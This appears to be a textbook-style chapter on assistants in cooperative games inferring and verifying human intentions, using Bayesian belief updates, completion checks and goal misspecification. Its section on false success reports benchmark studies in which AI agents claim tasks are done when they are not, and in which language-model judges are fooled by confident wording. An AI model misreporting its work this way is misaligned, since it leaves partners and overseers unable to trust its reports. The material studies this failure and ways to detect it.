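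The three groups made similar progress. The two with help wasted fewer moves, but help cost so much that the group without it tended to have more money left. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants who got help after a pause rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 on average, compared with 4.1 for those with a button. They also rated the quality and amount of help higher, at 4.8 compared with 3.8.

Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but both became significant when the researchers adjusted for how often participants used help or how much progress they made. The adjusted results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the type of help could itself have affected both help use and progress. Each participant also tried only one type, so the study doesn't show which they would have chosen after trying both.

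The button presses suggest that a pause is a useful sign that someone is stuck. Before asking for help, participants typically paused longer than they had before about 92 percent of their other actions in the same puzzle. They pressed the button after 4.7 seconds on average, while the automatic help arrived after 7.3 seconds. An assistant that waits for a long pause may therefore help later than the person would like, but it is less likely to interrupt someone who is still thinking.

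Players can react badly to help that comes too often. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes PEARL, an AI game helper that gave players unrequested advice after their moves. Four of the ten participants complained about the interruptions, including one who said PEARL gave feedback before they had finished their changes. Participants rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked PEARL's explanations when they had asked for them. In the Rush Hour study, by contrast, participants chose the length of the pause, and any move they made reset the timer.

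People's preferences also depended on how they approached the puzzle. In the Rush Hour group without help, 10 of the 12 participants who planned their moves said they would prefer help on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted help to arrive after failed attempts. Most of the group wanted only a small hint, often a single move. Among those who had help, two participants with a button suggested that the AI should step in when they were struggling, and one with automatic help would have preferred a button.

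## Judging whether the intention has been satisfied

An assistant also has to notice when it can stop helping. Suppose the assistant in the example kitchen believes with probability 0.79 that its partner wants Bob Soup, so it cooks and serves one. It would be a false success to move on if the partner wanted a different soup, and a missed stop to start a second Bob Soup that nobody wants. The evidence it needs to tell whether it is done depends on the kind of request.

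### When a request is finished

"Serve Bob Soup" is an intention to reach a goal state, so the assistant has finished as soon as the current game state $s_t$ belongs to the goal set $G$. The assistant can often check this kind of intention by looking at the kitchen, but a served soup leaves the kitchen, so here it has to check the score or the order list, or remember the delivery.

An assistant asked to "chop 3 tomatoes" has finished when $n_t - n_{t_0} \geq 3$, where $n_t$ is the number of tomatoes chopped from the start of the game to time $t$, and $t_0$ is the time of the request. The assistant needs a record of what has happened since the request, because counting the chopped tomatoes on the kitchen counter can give the wrong number. Some may have been chopped before the request, and others may already be in a pot. The assistant also has to know whether tomatoes chopped by its partner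 count toward the three and whether chopping a fourth would do any harm.

"Keep the pots full" requires the state to stay in $G$ at every step until the partner withdraws the request or the game ends. When the pots are full, the assistant is keeping up with the request but hasn't finished it.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets 25 tasks for simulated robots. A program checks only the final state for 21 of them, and checks whether a required event happened at some point during the task for the other four.

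The wording of a request may not reveal what kind of request it is. "Chop tomatoes" could mean one tomato, enough for the current orders, or a steady supply. Some requests also have no exact end point, such as asking a robot to move a little more to the left. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), which gives this example, argues that success should then ideally depend on whether the person is satisfied, so the best evidence is how they react.

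### How the Hierarchical Language Agent checks

In the Hierarchical Language Agent, the large language model that interprets requests also performs the completion check. For each check, it receives the interpreted request, the current orders with their time limits, the items in the kitchen and a list of what the assistant has done since the request. The list is compressed, so three tomatoes in a row appear as one action with the number 3. The model then does three things:

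1. It summarises, in at most 20 words, the actions that helped with the request.
2. It writes a chat message to the human partner.
3. It answers "yes" or "no" to whether the assistant's actions have fulfilled the request.

The check runs repeatedly while a request is outstanding. In speed tests by Liu and colleagues, each round took 1.88 seconds on average, including the chat message. A human player can make five or six moves in that time, so the assistant may start unnecessary work before it learns it has finished.

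Under the model's instructions, a request for a number of actions is complete once the assistant has done them all, and doing more is acceptable. A request to keep doing something is never complete, but the partner can end it with a message such as "Enough", which the assistant interprets as "None", meaning no request. Questions and messages without a request count as complete immediately.

When the answer is "yes", the agent deletes the interpreted intention and stops checking until the next request. It also raises $\alpha$, the weight on the game score $V$ in the formula it uses to choose its next step, $\log P_{\text{LLM}} + \alpha V$. For cooking a soup, $V$ is 0.54 if an unfinished order needs the soup and 0 otherwise.

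Suppose the assistant has served the Bob Soup its partner asked for, and the only remaining order is for Cathy Soup. The small model still assigns a probability of 0.6 to cooking Bob Soup and 0.3 to cooking Cathy Soup. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, Bob Soup scores −0.51 and Cathy Soup −0.93, so the assistant cooks another Bob Soup. With $\alpha$ at 2, Cathy Soup's score rises to −0.12, so the assistant cooks that instead. If the check fails to detect that the request is complete, the assistant makes a soup that nobody ordered.

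Liu and colleagues saw this happen in a version of the agent without the large model. This version kept $\alpha$ at its lower value and assumed that a request was complete after nine steps, roughly enough to make two soups from scratch. In the test, the human partner asked for one soup at the start, when there was a single order for it, and then only chopped ingredients. The agent kept making that soup after the order had gone. In one game it announced that Bob Soup was almost ready, although it had already served the soup and there were no more orders for it.

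The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the completion check, because this version also lacked the large model's interpretation of the request. But it does show that a fixed number of steps is a poor substitute for checking what has happened.

The full agent's check also has weaknesses. It covers only whether the assistant's own actions have fulfilled the request. If the partner chops the third tomato, the assistant's list still contains only two, so following the instructions would mean chopping another.

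Misinterpreting a request can also end it before the assistant acts. When a player asked, "Why are we always short of tomatoes?", the large model interpreted this as "None" instead of a hint to chop some. Since "None" counts as complete, the check cannot catch the mistake.

### The probability of satisfaction

The Hierarchical Language Agent settles on one interpretation and then checks whether it has carried it out. An assistant that keeps a belief over several goals can also take into account that it may have misunderstood. The probability that the current state $s$ satisfies the intention is the total belief in all the goals that $s$ fulfils:

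$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid s) = \sum_{\theta\,:\, s \in G_\theta} b(\theta)$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the set of states that count as success for goal $\theta$. After the assistant serves Bob Soup, the sum has one term, so the probability that the intention has been satisfied is 0.79. A check against only the most likely goal would return "done", which would be wrong in 21 percent of such cases if the assistant's beliefs are accurate.

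The sum can have more than one term. If the team had served both Bob Soup and Cathy Soup, the probability would be 0.96. The formula also separates the request from the intention. The partner said only "I need a tomato", and a chopped tomato fulfils that request whichever soup they want.

The assistant can keep learning about its partner's intention after it has served Bob Soup. Suppose the partner then fetches an onion. Someone who wanted Bob Soup would do this with probability 0.15, perhaps to get ahead with another order. Someone still waiting for Alice Soup or Cathy Soup, which both contain onion, would do it with probability 0.60.

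| Soup | Belief after serving Bob Soup | Likelihood of fetching an onion | Product | Belief after the onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Soup | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| Bob Soup | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.119 | 0.48 |
| Cathy Soup | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.42 |

The probability of satisfaction falls from 0.79 to 0.48, so the assistant has probably served the wrong soup. It can discover this only if it has kept its earlier beliefs. An assistant that deleted the goal as soon as it served the soup would have to treat the onion as the start of a new task.

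That would sometimes be right, as in a game where new orders keep arriving, because a satisfied partner is then much more likely to fetch an onion. If the likelihood under Bob Soup were 0.50 instead of 0.15, the probability of satisfaction would fall only to 0.76.

People also change their minds before a task is finished. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) tests how quickly a robot identifies the new goal after its partner switches. In its demonstration with a real robot, the person planned to make a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait. After that, a finished smoothie would not have satisfied the person's current intention. The human model therefore has to allow for three explanations of the onion: the soup was wrong, the partner has started something new, or they changed their mind while the assistant was cooking.

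How sure the assistant needs to be before it moves on depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose a false success loses 10 points because the right order expires, while a missed stop wastes time worth 2 points. If the probability of satisfaction is $p$, moving on loses $10(1-p)$ points on average and staying with the task loses $2p$. The assistant should move on only if

$$p > \frac{10}{10 + 2} = 0.83$$

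At 0.79, it should keep the task open a little longer and watch what its partner does, unless it can let the partner decide when to end the task.

So far, the assistant has known for certain what state the kitchen is in. If it has only partial observations $o$, such as a view that doesn't include the serving hatch, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid o) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, P(s \in G_\theta \mid o)$$

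If the assistant is 90 percent sure that the Bob Soup reached the customer, and is certain that no other soup did, the probability that its partner's intention has been satisfied is $0.79 \times 0.9 = 0.71$. The assistant can be wrong about what its partner wants or about what has happened in the kitchen, and better evidence about one doesn't correct a mistake about the other.

### Telling the partner

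Even when a completion check is correct, the two players can act on different beliefs if only one of them knows the result. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) asked what distinguishes a team from people who merely act at the same time. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but they aren't a team because, unlike drivers in a convoy, they haven't agreed to do something together.

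*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) summarises Cohen and Levesque's earlier account of a single agent's intentions. In this account, an agent with a *persistent goal* believes that the goal is not yet true, and gives it up once it believes that the goal has become true or never will.

Two people with the same persistent goal can still fail as a team. Suppose one driver leads another until the second knows the way home. If the leader privately concludes that the follower now knows the way, the leader's goal ends, and the leader can turn off without signaling even if the follower is still lost.

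A joint commitment rules this out. Under the version in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, a team member who privately discovers that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant must try to make this a mutual belief. This means that everyone believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. The leader would therefore have to signal before turning off.

In the kitchen, the assistant would have to tell its partner when it has served the soup, when the tomatoes have run out or when the order has expired. The version of the Hierarchical Language Agent that kept cooking an unordered soup failed before reaching this step, because it never detected that its goal had become irrelevant.

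*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) turns the duty into a rule that a software agent should send a message as soon as it believes the team has reached the goal. The message is unnecessary when every member can see this for themselves. In a shared kitchen, both players can usually see a soup being served, but only the human partner knows whether it was the soup they wanted. Their message is therefore the more important one, but they may not think to send it while busy cooking.

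The rule also requires an agent to be certain before it announces success. An assistant that puts the probability of satisfaction at 0.79 therefore cannot say "done", but it can still report the part it is sure of, such as "I've served a Bob Soup." In Liu and colleagues' tomato example, the report "I've chopped 3" let the partner reply "one more."

The partner's reply is strong evidence about what they want, but the partner can still be wrong about the state of the kitchen. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated user behavior that would make AI agents fail at tasks they could otherwise do. When these users gave little information or left a mistaken assumption uncorrected, the agents often failed because they trusted the users' reports without checking them. If a partner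 says that the soup is already in the pot, the assistant should still check the pot.

### Finishing a task and knowing it

Researchers can test whether an AI system knows what has happened by telling it the goal. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with VIGIL, a set of 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. The tasks involve no human partner or hidden intention. The AI agent must do something such as turn on a lamp, using only what it can see from its own position, and nobody tells it whether an action worked. It must end each task by reporting the result.

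VIGIL gives two scores. World completion, $W$, is 1 if the house satisfies the goal at the end of the attempt. Benchmark success, $B$, is 1 only if $W$ is 1 and the agent's last action was a report that matches the true state. The table shows average scores for five of the 20 models.

| | Finished the task ($W$) | Finished and reported correctly ($B$) | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
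| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 |

Doubao and InternVL finished almost the same number of tasks, but Doubao succeeded more than twice as often when success also required a correct report. InternVL lost points mostly because it didn't stop when it had reached the goal. It reached the goal in 399 tasks, and in 201 of those it used up its remaining steps without making a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly moved around the house.

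A small difference between the scores doesn't prove that a model judges completion well. Claude Sonnet 4 has a difference of only 4.1 points, yet in 69.9 percent of its attempts it reported that the task was done when the state of the house showed it wasn't. The difference is small because the model reported completion readily and finished few tasks, so it rarely finished one without reporting it. GPT-5.4 made a false report in 54.0 percent of attempts and Gemini in 24.6 percent.

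In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, between 65 and 88 percent of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The agent may have misjudged the situation, or it may have reported success to end a task it couldn't do. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Correct reports usually came within one or two steps of reaching the goal, so the agents either recognised completion quickly or failed to recognise it.

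The researchers then told the agents after each action whether they had been too far from an object or had run into an obstacle, but not whether the task was complete. Gemini's task completion rate rose by 13.9 percentage points, and it correctly reported nearly all of the additional completions. The share of attempts in which Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its benchmark success rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it ran out of steps more often. Feedback on single actions therefore helps an agent much more if it already connects its reports to what it sees.

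Newer models do better, although on different tasks. In Lyu and colleagues' robot tests, which also involved no human partner, an agent could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded. A hidden program then checked the result. The researchers ran Claude Opus 5 with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the robot's controls).

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5, researchers' harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
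|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Ended with a correct report | 90.7% | 66.7% | 56.0% |
| Failures reported as successes | 3 of 20 | 13 of 38 | 11 of 41 |
| Success reports that were true | 54 of 57 | 36 of 49 | 30 of 41 |

The last row is the most useful for a partner, who hears "done" and has to decide whether to rely on it. GPT-6 Astra's success reports were true about 95 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5's about 73 percent of the time with either harness. Part of the difference comes from GPT-6 Astra failing less often, which gives it fewer chances to report a false success. But it also correctly reported a larger share of its failures, 14 of 20, compared with 14 of 38 and 12 of 41 for Claude Opus 5 with the two harnesses. Many of the attempts without a report reached a time or action limit, so they don't show what the model would have concluded.

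### Why false success is hard to spot

Falsely reporting success does more damage than failing obviously because nobody knows there is anything to fix. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often AI agents that fail at a task still report success. One set of results comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated email, shopping, music and payment apps, with no human partner. An agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, and automatic tests check what it has changed.

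Agents reported "success" in 1,425 (75.8 percent) of the 1,879 failed attempts in which they had written a status. This doesn't mean that three quarters of all success reports were false, because the figure excludes successful attempts. It covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always wrote "success" when they finished. The models date from the time of GPT-4o.

Advani also studied 9,876 customer-service conversations between simulated customers and newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. False success made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but 3 percent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also act and check the result. This is encouraging for cooperative games, where the human partner can often see what the assistant has done. But telecom was the only group of tasks with this feature, and other differences between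 the groups may have contributed to the lower rate.

One remedy is to have another language model read the record and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service conversations, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. AUROC here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

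Confident wording influenced the judges, who rated conversations that ended with a claim of completion as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure, whatever had happened. In AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, they tended to treat a long, complicated list as a sign of success. The best AUROC there was 0.54. Telling the judges that looking up information doesn't change anything helped GPT-4o somewhat but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse.

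The Hierarchical Language Agent also checks completion by having a language model read a list of actions, so it may have a similar weakness, although Advani didn't test it. Its lists are much shorter and its requests simpler, which should make the judgment easier.

Much simpler programs did better than the judges. A classifier trained on examples of real and false success used the words that distinguished them, and reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service tasks it hadn't seen. In AppWorld, a classifier based on the sequence of actions reached 0.95. A typical warning sign was an agent that repeatedly looked up data, such as payments or liked songs, then reported success without changing anything.

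Reviewing the most suspicious tenth of the customer-service conversations would catch 72 percent of the false successes if the classifier picked them, and 13 percent if the best judge did. However, half of the classifier's warnings would be false alarms, and it did much worse when moved between airline and retail tasks without retraining. It can help people choose which conversations to review, but they still need to check the result.

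*HODAgent* (2026) evaluates humanoid robots that carry out spoken requests. A program checks whether the robot reached the right places and performed the required actions, and a separate AI judge assesses what the robot said. The judge can't overrule the program on what physically happened. Issuing a command doesn't count as evidence that it worked. An assistant in a kitchen should likewise record "the tomato is chopped" only after seeing the chopped tomato.

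### Requiring evidence before stopping

An assistant can apply the same principle to itself by refusing to stop until it can point to evidence for every part of the task. Jason Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls this *evidence-carrying termination*. It uses a list of requirements that the agent can't change and a record of every action and its result. When the agent believes it has finished, it submits a certificate that links each requirement to entries in the record. A program without a language model then checks the certificate:

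1. The certificate has to belong to this task and this version of the record.
2. It has to cover every requirement.
3. Each entry it cites has to exist and describe an action that succeeded.
4. The entries have to concern the right things and the right period.
5. If the answer involves a calculation, the program repeats it and has to get the same result.

If any check fails, the agent has to continue, and the program reports what is missing. In the kitchen, the requirement might be one Bob Soup served since the partner's request. The program would then reject a certificate that cited a Cathy Soup, a Bob Soup served before the request, or a failed delivery.

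Jason Liu tested the method on invented data tasks, such as looking up values, adding them or comparing two periods. These tasks had no human partner either. In the main experiment, agents started with the work either complete or unfinished, and Liu used four methods to decide when the agents could stop. One was the controller of an existing system, which accepted many claims of completion without further checks. Another was a language model that read the full record.

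| | Stopped too early, unfinished work | Refused to stop, complete work | Finished with support, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

An agent could avoid stopping too early by never stopping, so the other two columns matter too. Evidence-carrying termination accepted all the complete work and finished slightly more tasks than the controller. The language model let some agents stop too early and kept others working after they had finished.

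On average, evidence-carrying termination took 0.90 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) and 2.34 more seconds per attempt than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a US cent more. The money hardly matters, but an Overcooked player can make about seven moves in 2.34 seconds. A game assistant would probably have to use quick checks for chopped vegetables and save the full procedure for steps it can't undo, such as serving a soup.

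The perfect record is also less surprising because most of the faults in the experiment, such as a missing requirement or evidence about the wrong thing, were ones the program's checks were designed to catch. The main analysis covered only 22 different tasks, and the experiment used one language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The method also depends on a correct list of requirements, which the assistant has to infer in a cooperative game. A valid certificate could make the assistant certain that it had served a Bob Soup, but the probability that its partner wanted one would still be 0.79.

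## When the inferred goal is wrong

When the assistant holds a belief of 0.79 in Bob Soup, it assumes that the partner wants one of the soups on its list. Suppose the partner in the example kitchen wants David Soup, which needs lettuce, onion and tomato, but the designer left it off the list. The partner says nothing, chops a lettuce and then chops a tomato.

Someone making Bob Soup has only the tomato left to chop, so suppose they would chop it next with probability 0.80. Someone making Alice Soup would do so with probability 0.10. Someone making Cathy Soup, who must have chopped the lettuce by mistake, still needs both other ingredients and would chop the tomato with probability 0.45.

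| Soup | Belief after the lettuce | Likelihood of chopping tomato | Product | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Soup | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Bob Soup | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.80 |
| Cathy Soup | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| David Soup | not considered | – | – | not considered |

If the assistant now serves a Bob Soup, a completion check against the most likely goal will return "done" even though the onion is missing. The calculated probability of satisfaction doesn't reveal the mistake either. It is 0.80 instead of zero because the calculation includes only goals on the list.

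More evidence may not help. Suppose the partner adds an onion while the lettuce and tomato are still in the pot. This spoils every soup on the list, so we assume someone making any of them would do it with probability 0.02. Bayes' rule only compares the goals with each other, and the onion is equally unlikely under all three, so the belief in Bob Soup stays at 0.80.

An assistant can also consider the right goal but assign it a low probability, because its prior favors other goals too strongly or its model of the human is wrong.

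### Checking whether any goal fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot ask whether any of its goals explains what the person is doing. Like the navigation robot described earlier, theirs infers the rationality parameter $\beta$ together with the goal:

$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(a^H \mid s; \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta)$$

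If the best-fitting $\beta$ is low for every goal the robot considers, the person's actions look almost random under all of them, and the robot's *situational confidence* is low.

A simplified version can be applied to the kitchen example. Suppose the assistant initially considers it equally likely that the partner is making a soup on the list or acting at random. A random cook would chop each ingredient with probability 1/3 and later add an onion to the pot with probability 0.20.

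| | Probability that a listed soup explains the partner | Overall belief in Bob Soup |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| After the lettuce | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| After the tomato | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| After the onion goes into the pot | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The onion now makes the assistant much less sure that the partner wants Bob Soup, as it should, although it doesn't show that the partner wants David Soup. This evidence comes late, because the first two steps towards David Soup are exactly what a cook making Bob Soup would do, so the assistant was most confident after the tomato. If it had served the soup then, it would have had no warning that it was wrong.

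Bobu and colleagues found the same weakness with a real robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. They were trying to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot's model didn't include. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every goal in its model. From another, some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect it.

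The method can also produce low confidence in a goal that is already in the robot's model. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula favoured moving the cup straight down to the table and keeping it there, so the goal seemed to explain each single demonstration poorly. The robot identified the goal clearly only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

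A longer list of goals is less likely to omit the right one, but an omission is harder to detect because some wrong goal is more likely to fit the partner's actions. The robot may then need many more observations before no goal on the list can explain them all.

### Learning less from a correction that makes no sense

The right response to low confidence depends on the task. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask when it and the person are working together. If the person only occasionally corrects the robot's own work, the robot could ignore corrections it can't explain.

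For corrections by hand, they developed a gradual version. When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Suppose someone twists the arm to hold a cup upright, but the robot's model includes only the cup's height. Most of the twist then looks like wasted effort, so $\hat{\beta}$ is low.

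The robot converts $\hat{\beta}$ into a probability $w$ that the correction concerns something in its model, and changes its estimate of what the person wants by

$$\hat{\theta}' = \hat{\theta} - \alpha\, w\, \left(\Phi_{\text{corrected}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\Phi$ lists the features of a path, such as its height above the table. Earlier methods in effect set $w$ to 1, so they would learn something about height from a twist that had nothing to do with height.

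Another 12 people tested both methods. When they corrected something the robot didn't know about, the new method ended up significantly closer to the movement they were asked to teach, but the two methods didn't differ significantly when the robot did know about it. Participants' ratings of the methods differed significantly on unwanted changes, but not on whether the robot finished the task or understood what they wanted. This is to be expected, since learning less from a confusing correction prevents new mistakes but doesn't supply the missing goal.

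### What confident help towards the wrong goal does to people

In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a robot helps with a goal its user doesn't have. Eleven people steered a simulated robot arm with a keyboard while the robot added its own movements. The robot knew the target in one task but not in another. In a third, the user wanted to pour out a cup, a skill the robot had never learned.

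Standard assistance, which takes more control as the arm approaches a goal the robot considers likely, worked well for the known target. In the other two tasks, the right path ran close to a target the robot knew. The robot took over and steered towards that target, so users had to resist it. In the pouring task, it sometimes forced them to the wrong place and kept them from pouring. The resulting movements were smooth, so a measure of smoothness alone would have made this look like good help.

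Basing the robot's share of control on its belief instead of its distance from a goal would have been no safer. When the researchers moved the arm along an ideal path to a target the robot didn't know about, its belief in a wrong target quickly went to 1 because that target fitted the motion better than the other known targets did. Its situational confidence, however, stayed low throughout.

Their own method uses this confidence to divide control:

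$$u = \min\left(1, \tfrac{1}{\hat{\beta}}\right) u_{\text{human}} + \left[1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{1}{\hat{\beta}}\right)\right] u_{\text{robot}}$$

The person supplies a quarter of the movement when $\hat{\beta}$ is 4 and has full control when it is 1 or below. In the two unfamiliar tasks, users pressed significantly fewer keys and stayed significantly closer to the intended path than with standard assistance. They were receiving almost no assistance in these tasks, and they did about as well as users with none.

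Users still gave this version low ratings for understanding and usefulness. Ratings rose only after users had demonstrated each new task five times and the robot had added it to its list. Compared with no help, the robot's help then reduced both effort and wasted movement for pouring, but only effort for the new target. Handing back control is therefore a good first response to a missing goal, but a partner who expects help will also want the assistant to learn the goal.

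Zurek and colleagues point out that a very clumsy user with a familiar goal could look like someone doing something new. Most of the 11 users had a technical background, and all the tests were in simulation.

### When one action cannot overcome the prior

Situational confidence doesn't help in the block-building game described earlier, where a human and a robot each place one of the last two blocks. Placing a block at the side makes sense for either shape, so the move never looks surprising, but a robot that initially favoured the tall shape may still build it.

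Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, who analysed this game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, derived a limit on how much the robot can learn. Suppose an action is one of $k$ equally good actions for the true goal and one of $m$ for the only alternative, where $k$ is no larger than $m$. If the robot starts with belief $b$ in the true goal and assumes a perfectly rational human who ignores its reaction, its belief afterwards is

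$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

Placing a block at the side is the only best move for the low shape and one of two for the tall shape. This makes $k$ equal to 1 and $m$ equal to 2, so the belief in the low shape rises from $b$ to at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

The action can therefore at most double the odds on the low shape. Doubling the odds raises a belief of 1/3 to exactly 0.5, so the human can't get the low shape if the robot's initial belief in it is below 1/3.

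The robot gets stuck with the wrong goal because it finishes the shape after a single human move. In the kitchen, suppose the assistant starts with a belief of 0.8 in Bob Soup and 0.1 in each of the others, perhaps because Bob Soup is popular. The partner wants Alice Soup and chops a lettuce, which raises the belief in Bob Soup to 0.87. They then chop an onion, and if the likelihoods for onion mirror those for tomato above, Alice Soup and Bob Soup are tied at 0.47. The strong prior delays the correct inference here but doesn't prevent it, provided the assistant hasn't already served the wrong soup.

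### Assuming that people choose actions to inform

To escape the limit without extra moves, Lazarski and Fisac change what the robot assumes about the human. They build up the assumption in four steps:

1. A human who ignores the robot picks any best action for their goal.
2. A simple robot interprets the human's action on that basis and responds, usually but not always with the action it considers best.
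3. A second human predicts how the simple robot would respond to each action and chooses accordingly.
4. The robot that actually plays assumes that its partner reasons like the second human.

Suppose each correctly placed block earns 1 point, each wrong one loses 1, and the simple robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in the low shape. With the simple robot's rationality parameter at 1, the second human can expect these scores:

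| Human's goal | Place the block at the side | Place the block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Placing the block at the side is now the better move only for someone who wants the low shape. If the human is perfectly rational, the move becomes the clear signal described earlier, and the robot's belief at the fourth step goes from 0.2 to 1.

Whether the robot recovers from a wrong inference depends on how reliably the human follows these scores. In this example, with the human's $\beta$ at 1, the belief rises only to 0.31, too low to change what the robot builds. It reaches 0.53 with $\beta$ at 3 and 0.95 with $\beta$ at 10.

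Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible teamwork when every goal has its own signalling actions and signalling takes no extra work. Their program checks both conditions before using the method. The block game passes because putting a block on top first is no extra work for someone who wants the tall shape.

### What if the human isn't teaching?

Milli and Dragan (2019) had earlier warned in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that treating people as teachers can backfire. In their terms, a *literal* human simply pursues their goal, while a *pedagogic* human chooses actions to teach the robot. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes.

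In one example, a robot watches a person walk and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is too, a literal human chooses between them at random, while a pedagogic human walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden at first, and the human takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, infers a probability of 2/3 that the grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the human is pedagogic, becomes certain that it is forbidden, and is wrong whenever a literal human was allowed on the grass but happened to take the pavement.

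Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking a literal human for a teacher is never better than the opposite mistake. Let $U(H, R)$ be the shared score of a human and a robot, with $L$ for literal and $P$ for pedagogic. Then

$$U(H_P, R_P) \geq U(H_P, R_L) \geq U(H_L, R_L) \geq U(H_L, R_P)$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for the pedagogic human. The second holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for the literal human.

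The block game shows how large the difference can be. The table gives the chance of building the right shape when the human is perfectly rational and wants the low shape 20 percent of the time, as the robot believes.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 80% | 100% |
| Literal human | 80% | 60% |

The literal robot always chooses the tall shape, which is right 80 percent of the time. The pedagogic robot builds the low shape whenever the human wants it. But a literal human who wants the tall shape places the block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds the low one.

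Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or dangerous, and each robot had to infer which colours were safe. Half the participants earned points only for their own route. The other half knew that somebody else would learn from their route, and earned points for that person's success too.

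The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. With people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, though this difference wasn't significant. It did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly, so the problem was that real people teach differently from the model.

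Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 percent of the people who were trying to teach. When the researchers simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points and the literal robot's hardly changed. But that drop would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

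Improving the model's predictions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another example by Milli and Dragan has two goals and three actions. The first action occurs only with goal 1 and the third only with goal 2, so only the second is ambiguous. In nine observations, the second action comes once from someone with goal 1 and twice from someone with goal 2.

One model gives the middle action the same probability under both goals. It predicts the nine actions well, but under this model the middle action provides no evidence about the goal. Another model makes the middle action twice as likely under goal 2, which is the right ratio for inferring the goal in these observations, but it underestimates how often people with goal 2 take the third action. The first model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the second does, yet the second gives the true goals a higher probability,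 0.148 compared with 0.125. This is a good reason to test whole assistants, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their eight human models, instead of choosing a human model by its prediction error alone.

### The reply and what it leaves open

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pedagogic robot is more responsive to people even if its model of them is wrong. In the block game, the robot's partner can always get either shape by choosing the right first move.

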